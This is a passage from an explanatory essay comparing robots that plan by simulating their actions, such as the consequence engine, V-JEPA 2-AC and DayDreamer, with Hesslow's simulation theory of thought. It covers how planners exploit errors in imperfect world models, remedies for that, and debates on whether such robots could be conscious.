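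Poor plan rankings sometimes came from the way outcomes were scored rather than from wrong predictions. In the maze, the ranking became almost perfect when Zhang and Li replaced each plan's predicted result with the real one. The same change barely helped in the block-pushing task, because the distance between two image codes was a poor measure of how close the block was to its target. Even with a perfect forward model, the planner would often have picked the wrong plan. A robot that learns its model from data still faces the difficulty of scoring outcomes, which arose with the weights and thresholds in Winfield's ethical robots.

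On real robots, the problem appears as overconfident predictions. In *Grounded in Contact* (2026), a robot chose 15 grasps using a model that predicted a single outcome for each action. The model predicted 12 successes, but only 7 of the grasps succeeded. Attempts to pick things up succeeded about twice as often with models that predicted a range of possible outcomes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether better training could rule out such failures. It calls a model exploitable if some behaviour A is better than another behaviour B in reality but worse in the model. The paper proves that if the agent can choose from a large enough range of behaviours, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable, except those that rank all behaviours correctly or rate them all equal. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the two misranked behaviours might both be bad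 ones that no search would pick. But a model that predicts accurately on average can still be exploitable, since a single large mistake in the wrong place is enough.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to plan fewer steps ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a horizon within which a milder version of the problem cannot occur. V-JEPA 2-AC is an extreme case, since it plans only one step ahead. With a short horizon, though, the robot can't find a plan that first takes it further from its goal, such as going round an obstacle, unless someone supplies intermediate goals.

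Replanning limits the damage, as it did for the e-pucks in the corridor. In Zhang and Li's maze, it raised the success rate from 77 to 91 per cent. But it works only if mistakes are reversible, and a robot that has knocked a glass off the table cannot undo that by replanning.

Another remedy is to train several models and distrust a plan when their predictions disagree. Suppose five models predict that plan A will end 5, 6, 5, 6 and 5 centimetres from the goal, and that plan B will end 0, 1, 0, 30 and 25 centimetres away. A robot using only the first model would choose B. A robot that averages all five would choose A, because the average is 5.4 centimetres for A and 11.2 for B. Lipson's four-legged robot sought out the movements on which its models disagreed because it could learn most from them, but a robot trying to complete a task should avoid such movements.

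Such a group, or ensemble, cannot help if all its members make the same mistake. In the task with the wall, Tian and colleagues traced the bad plans to errors in the training data, where the recorded positions did not match the pictures. Five models trained on those data would probably all make the same wrong prediction. Looking for implausible predictions did not help much either. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked realistic, so the endings of most bad plans looked as realistic as those of good plans.

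What did help was to check whether a plan agreed with its own prediction. Tian and colleagues trained a small inverse model to look at two successive predicted states and work out how far the agent must have moved between them. If a plan moves the agent 10 centimetres to the right but the predicted states show it 40 centimetres farther right, something is wrong, and the program adds a penalty to the plan's score:

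score = predicted distance to goal + λ × mismatch

The number λ sets how much the mismatch counts, and the robot picks the candidate with the lowest score. In the task with the wall, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 per cent and added at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time. In a task where an arm moves a cube, it raised the success rate from 70 to 81 per cent, even though the robot was already replanning. All these tests took place in simulation. The check also cannot detect a prediction that is consistent but wrong, for instance when the model correctly predicts the arm's movement but not whether the cube will slip.

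A designer can also address the cause. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a search proposes actions unlike any in the training data, where the model is least reliable. It proposes carrying out those actions in an accurate simulator, recording the outcomes and training the model on them. DayDreamer does something similar on the real robot. If its actor learns a behavior that works only in the model, the robot tries it, fails, and adds the failure to the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC can't correct its model this way because the model stays fixed after training.

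The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends search only where comparing alternatives is worth the delay and where replanning, uncertainty estimates or another check limits the model's errors.

### Who cites the cognitive theory

Very little of this work builds on Hesslow's. The 2006 paper on the four-legged robot cites neuroscientists such as Gerald Edelman, but not Hesslow. It suggests that its method might shed light on how animals model their own bodies, but says that organisms are unlikely to have explicit models like the robot's. Lipson does compare his robots with people. He asks readers to close their eyes and imagine taking a step backward, and he describes self-modelling as "a primitive form of self-awareness".

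DayDreamer uses the word "imagination" throughout but cites no cognitive theory. V-JEPA 2 opens with the idea that people have an internal model of the world, citing Craik, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. Its planning method comes from other fields. The cross-entropy method comes from optimization research, and the practice of planning several steps, taking one and planning again comes from control engineering. Engineers would have had reason to combine the two even without Craik's idea of small-scale models.

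## Where the comparison with human thinking is weak

Most engineers who train world models do not mention Hesslow. Vanderelst and Winfield put his theory in the title of their 2017 paper on ethical robots, but they took little of the robot's design from it. They complain that cognitive scientists usually take the ability to simulate for granted and leave the processes behind it vague, so they based their simulator on what the task required rather than on findings about the brain.

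The robots might still resemble people in ways nobody planned. Some of the differences between robots and people are superficial, but others concern what the theory claims.

### One set of machinery or two

In Hesslow's theory, the brain simulates with its ordinary motor and sensory machinery, whereas the consequence engine is a separate program. If someone switches the engine off, the robot drives as before and loses only its ability to predict the results of its actions. On Hesslow's theory, hardly any injury could take away a person's foresight and leave their movement intact. The engine runs a copy of the robot's controller, but the copy and the original work at the same time without interfering with each other, so an e-puck can turn right while the engine simulates a left turn.

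People find it harder to imagine one action while performing another. Hesslow cites a 1998 experiment by Wexler and colleagues in which turning an object by hand interfered with turning one in the imagination. He would expect this if both tasks need the same machinery. People can plan dinner while walking home, but those activities probably use different levels of the motor system.

A covert action also affects a person's brain and body. Hesslow's lecture slides mention a 1996 study in which activity in the motor cortex during imagined movement reached about 30 per cent of its level during real movement. People who imagine exercising their legs breathe faster, and their hearts speed up in proportion to the imagined effort. When an e-puck simulates a turn, its motors receive nothing. This difference may not matter much, since a faster heartbeat probably doesn't help anyone imagine running.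 It matters much more whether the same machinery both acts and simulates, because Hesslow and Grush disagree about that.

### Learned models and written ones

Vanderelst and Winfield write that, according to the simulation theory, thinking requires building a model of the environment. Hesslow would avoid the word "model", but that disagreement is mostly about words.

A more substantial difference is where the model comes from. A rat learns what follows a left turn by turning left, whereas the designers of the consequence engine wrote the walls into the simulator and supplied the other robots' control program. DayDreamer and V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict from recorded actions and their results, so in this respect they are closer to Hesslow's theory than the consequence engine is, even though the consequence engine paper names the theory in its title.

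### How many options people weigh

Vanderelst and Winfield justify the Ethical Layer's short list of destinations by citing *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex* (Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, 2014). The researchers combined a computational model with brain scans and concluded that people track the strategy they are using and two or three alternatives. In Medical Xpress' *Upfront and personal* (2014), Koechlin explains that the events of most interest, in which someone creates a new strategy, happened only about 30 times in 1,500 trials, so the researchers tested 40 people in two sessions, about twice the usual numbers.

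In this research, a strategy is a whole set of pairings between stimuli and responses, together with the results to expect, rather than an action that someone tries out in imagination. *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity* (Collins and Koechlin, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which 22 people responded to each stimulus, one of three digits, by pressing one of four buttons. For each digit, one button paid off 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. After 36 to 54 trials, the correct buttons changed without warning.

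People recovered from a change faster in the session where the same three sets kept returning than in the session where every set was new. Soon after an old set returned, a success with one digit also helped them with the other digits, so they seem to have remembered the set as a whole.

In the model that best fitted these choices, people estimate how likely each strategy is to suit the present situation, and how likely it is that none of them does. A strategy takes control if its probability is above one half, so at most one can be in control at a time. As a simplified example, suppose a person gives strategy A a probability of 0.8, strategy B 0.1 and "neither" 0.1. She presses the button that A recommends, and it does not pay. The chance of this was 0.1 if A is right and 0.9 if B is right, since B recommends a different button. If neither is right, it was 0.7, because a button picked at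 random pays 30 per cent of the time. Multiplying each probability by the matching chance gives

A: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

neither: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

These add up to 0.24, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29. No strategy has a probability above one half, so the person builds a new one from strategies she remembers and tries it out.

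The model rates strategies by how well they have predicted results so far. The Ethical Layer instead simulates each destination and compares the results. Someone with a single strategy for getting across town might still imagine six routes, so the research only loosely supports using a short list of simulated actions.

Koechlin's account also fits awkwardly with Hesslow's theory. *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (Koechlin, 2014) proposes that the prefrontal cortex gained new abilities as it evolved. On this account, rodents judge a strategy only after seeing its results, while primates can also judge it before they act. Only humans, using a region at the very front of the brain, can assess alternatives they are not currently following. Hesslow argues that human thought required no new kind of circuit. The two views are compatible if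 the human region uses ordinary circuits, and a rat could anticipate a dark box without comparing strategies. Vanderelst and Winfield cite both but do not discuss how they fit together.

People can invent an option when the familiar ones fail, which is perhaps their clearest difference from the robots. The robot in the corridor experiment picks one of its 18 targets even if all of them are dangerous. ReaCog is a modest exception, because it searches for movements that it would not normally make in its current situation. V-JEPA 2-AC differs from people in considering many more options, 800 movements at a time.

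### Detail, emotion and perception

In Hesslow's theory, the general command "go to Paris" can bring the Eiffel Tower to mind directly. Vanderelst and Winfield instead propose a robot architecture that would evaluate a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221, by translating it into tasks and then into movements, and simulating those. This could reveal dangers that the general description leaves out, such as a wet floor on the way, but it takes a lot of computing. Even at 600 times real speed, simulating one five-minute delivery takes half a second, which is all the time the corridor robot has for a decision. In the experiments, the ethical robot simulated only straight walks.

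In Hesslow's theory, learned emotions such as the rats' fear of the dark box determine which actions go ahead. The ethical robot's designers told its program which table was dangerous, and a formula calculated the scores. If the robot had fallen over at the other table, its score for that table would have stayed the same. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that robots should judge actions by predicted emotions, at least under time pressure, but their program measures distances. A formula is easier to inspect than a learned fear, which is a good reason to prefer it in a safety device. Robots can also learn values, as DayDreamer's critic does, so only some designs have this weakness.

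Motion capture gave both the e-pucks and the NAO robots the positions of everything that mattered, while people have to perceive such things for themselves. Barbara Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, points out that a working model usually contains features that its builders need to run it but do not regard as part of their hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that checking predicted outcomes makes a robot safer, motion capture is such a feature. Motion capture is a more serious problem for a test of Hesslow's theory, because a robot that does not perceive these things cannot simulate perceiving them. CRONOS and Hoffmann's robot did simulate perception, using pictures.

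### Similar functions, different mechanisms

Roboticists can reply that they meant only a functional likeness. A robot might predict, compare and choose without any of the brain's machinery, just as Kelvin's tide predictor calculated tides without using water. Vanderelst and Winfield defend their robot this way, checking it against Marques and Holland's requirements for functional imagination. They conclude, correctly by that definition, that the robot has a minimal form of functional imagination because it can represent situations that have not happened, evaluate them and simulate several alternatives.

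This defence makes the connection to Hesslow much looser. A chess program also predicts, compares and chooses. Marques and Holland exclude it because it has no body, but a body would not change how the program picks a move. Hesslow's rat does not compare its options side by side, so a robot that scores all its options and takes the best one is closer to Craik's idea of trying out alternatives than to Hesslow's account.

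### What a working robot can show about brains

Two systems that behave alike may work differently. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, and Webb discusses it as a difficulty for all models. For example, Ziemke and colleagues' robot drove almost the same lap with and without its sensor, even though its inputs were very different and it used different hidden units. A person and a robot that both avoid a hole could easily differ even more in how they work. People also do not always seem to need simulation, since some solve imagery tasks without imagery, and a simple rule can answer some physical questions.

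The robots show that a loop of predicting and acting is sufficient for some behaviour. This is useful because, as the biologist John Maynard Smith complained in a remark Webb quotes, biologists often assert in words that a mechanism will produce some result when it won't. Hesslow's account of blind walking was open to that complaint until someone implemented it in a robot, and the first attempt failed. Such evidence can also weaken arguments that some other mechanism is necessary. Shanahan's robot is a counterexample to the argument that Tolman and Gleitman's rats must have had a map because nothing simpler could have kept them from the dark box, although the rats may still have had one.

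Webb (2000) adds in *What does robotics offer animal behaviour?* that a robot tests a proposed controller in a real environment. Much of the work closest to Hesslow's theory lacks this advantage, because the robots in Ziemke's experiments, Shanahan's experiments, the apartment experiments and ReaCog's first tests were all computer simulations.

Researchers disagree about how closely a robot must resemble an animal to explain it. *Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?* (2001), a commentary on Webb's paper, demands that every variable and mechanism in the model have a real counterpart. Few if any of the robots that simulate their actions would meet this demand, and it seems excessive, because a robot on wheels can still be used to test an idea about memory. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* more reasonably criticises researchers who invent a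 mechanism when biologists already know something about the real one. It compares judging such a model only by its behaviour to working with one's good hand tied behind one's back. A robot meant to explain a rat's choice at a junction should therefore also predict what happens in the rat's brain.

### The closest designs, and a real test

No robot so far has all the parts of Hesslow's theory, but several have some of them:

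| Design | Does the acting machinery also simulate? | Source of predictions | Can it hold actions back? | What evaluates the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziemke and colleagues' robot | Yes | Evolved network | No | Nothing |
| Robot in *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* | Yes | Rules learned from demonstrations | Yes | Nothing |
| Shanahan's robot | Partly | A second loop of artificial neurons | Yes | Reward and punish neurons |
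| ReaCog | Yes, the leg controllers | Built-in body model | Yes | A check for balance |
| Consequence engine | No, a copy of the controller | Hand-written simulator | Yes | A formula |

The apartment robot probably comes closest in how it simulates, although its imagined journeys took the wrong amount of time. If it also had Shanahan's veto, triggered by learned fears, it would have every main part of the theory. Even then, a successful run would only show again that the mechanism can work.

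A real test of the simulation theory would need to compare it with a rival theory. Researchers could build two robots with the same body and training. In the first, the networks that steer and perceive would also simulate, as Hesslow proposes. The second would have a separate network for prediction, like Grush's emulator. Before the experiment, the researchers would publish what each robot should do in situations where the theories predict different behavior. They would then compare both robots with people.

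One such situation is imagining one movement while making another. The shared-network robot should have trouble simulating a left turn while it turns right, and less trouble while it turns left. The emulator robot should be able to do both. If people's errors also depended on direction, that would support Hesslow's theory. A general slowing would not be enough to support it, because counting backwards also slows imagined movements, even though it doesn't involve left or right.

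Marques and colleagues report that faults in an architecture for functional imagination can have effects that resemble certain human pathologies. Researchers could disable part of each robot's perceptual network. The shared-network robot should then lose the ability to imagine whatever it can no longer perceive, while the emulator robot might keep it. Comparing the robots with patients who have similar injuries would also show which robot is the better model.

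The best evidence for the comparison would be a human habit that appeared in a robot without anyone programming it. Hesslow describes experiments in which people recalled a scene while looking at a blank screen. Their eyes tended to move as if they were scanning the scene, and the more closely these movements matched the ones they had made when first viewing it, the better they remembered it. A robot with a movable camera might also move its camera while recalling a scene, if the camera commands helped call up the remembered views.

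The researchers would also have to rule out other explanations for a failure. They could first check that both robots perform well with their sensors on, so that nobody could later blame a small network or a short-range sensor. They should also let the robots recover from mistakes. Ziemke and colleagues note that their evaluation method could discard a promising robot after one collision, whereas a blindfolded person who brushes against a wall can correct course and walk on.

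### Does simulation produce an inner world?

Hesslow claims that simulation explains the appearance of an inner world as well as behaviour. When people imagine a tree, they seem to see one, although there is no tree in front of them or inside their heads. Hesslow compares this to seeing a person in a mirror. Nobody is behind the glass, but the light reaching the eyes resembles the light from a real person. Similarly, activity that starts inside the brain can resemble the activity caused by seeing a real tree. He argues that an organism that can act covertly and perceive the results will unavoidably seem to have an inner world.

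In *Must Machines Be Zombies?*, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) applied this argument to a simple robot that can simulate perception. They argued that the robot already has the core of an inner world, and that it, or an extended version that uses no fundamentally new principle, has subjective experience in the same sense as people do.

In his lecture slides, Hesslow raises an obvious objection to this. The robot's prediction causes a wheel to turn, which leads to another prediction, and so on, so the process may be nothing more than a causal chain. If it counts as an inner world, then all events inside a machine should count too. He answers by imagining a robot that could respond in many ways to the same simulated input, for example by describing an obstacle or drawing it. This is a sensible way to distinguish a simulated perception from a signal. But the Khepera that drove blind in Ziemke's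 experiment would fail this test. It could respond to its self-generated readings only by turning its wheels, and the readings were so unlike real ones that it could hardly have used them to draw a rod.

Passing the test would not show whether a robot experienced anything. The philosopher David Chalmers asks why physical processes give rise to an inner life, and Hesslow acknowledges that Chalmers seems to want more than an account of the mechanism. An example in the slides suggests why Hesslow thinks the mechanism may be enough. Seeing a ball prepares a person to kick it, catch it or point at it, and one response prevails. Hesslow asks when the person became conscious of the ball, and answers, "It didn't!" Instead, the prepared responses call up further simulated perceptions, which let the person say afterwards that she saw the ball and thought about kicking it.

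This explains how people can report an experience, but a machine could give such reports without having one. *Consciousness Engineered* describes a robot with internal models of an apple, of itself and of its own attention to the apple. When asked whether it is aware of the apple, the robot searches these models and answers that it is, because they describe its attention as awareness. White (2016) discusses a similar difficulty raised by the philosopher Piotr Boltuc, who considers robots already conscious in a functional sense. The difficulty is that AI mechanisms could in principle perform every function that people attribute to phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience as it feels from within. If so, testing what a robot can do will not settle whether it feels anything.

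The connection between simulators and consciousness is older than the consequence engine. According to Winfield, the idea of putting a simulator inside a robot emerged among researchers working on machine consciousness, including the engineers Owen Holland and Rod Goodman. Their paper *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?* starts from the observation that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the ones they consider highly intelligent. In engineering, the most intelligent controllers predict with a model and adapt it. Something in the structure of such controllers might therefore make consciousness possible. Holland and Goodman proposed to start with a simple robot and make its surroundings more and more challenging, so that it had to become more intelligent.

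The argument justifies looking for consciousness in robots that decide by internal simulation, but it is weak evidence that they are conscious. We may suspect that an animal is conscious because of the same signs that make us judge it intelligent. If so, the suspicion and the judgment would go together whether or not the animal is conscious. Hardly anyone suspects the model-based predictive controllers that run oil refineries of being conscious, though they also simulate the results of actions before choosing one.

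The CRONOS paper *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) suggests that a robot's model of itself, acting within its model of the world, might be a useful analogue of a conscious entity. It borrows the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's notion of a transparent self-model, which the system using it does not recognize as a model. Calling this an analogue is more cautious than Hesslow and Jirenhed's claim. Gamez (2008) distinguishes machines with an architecture that someone claims is a cause or correlate of human consciousness from machines that are phenomenally conscious. Building a machine of the first kind does not show that it is also of the second kind.

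The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks the sense that something is missing misleads us. We have the same reaction to a leech, whose nervous system is small enough for researchers to map. What we see there seems to leave no room for experience. While we understand the human brain poorly, we can suppose it has some further ingredient, but a full explanation might look just as mechanical. McDermott concludes that an intelligent robot would have to exhibit something very much like consciousness, and that this is what human consciousness is.

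His argument shows that we cannot rule out experience in a machine merely because we understand how it works. It does not show that a loop of predictions is enough for experience. It also concerns intelligent robots, and a Khepera that can drive blind round four corridors is far from intelligent.
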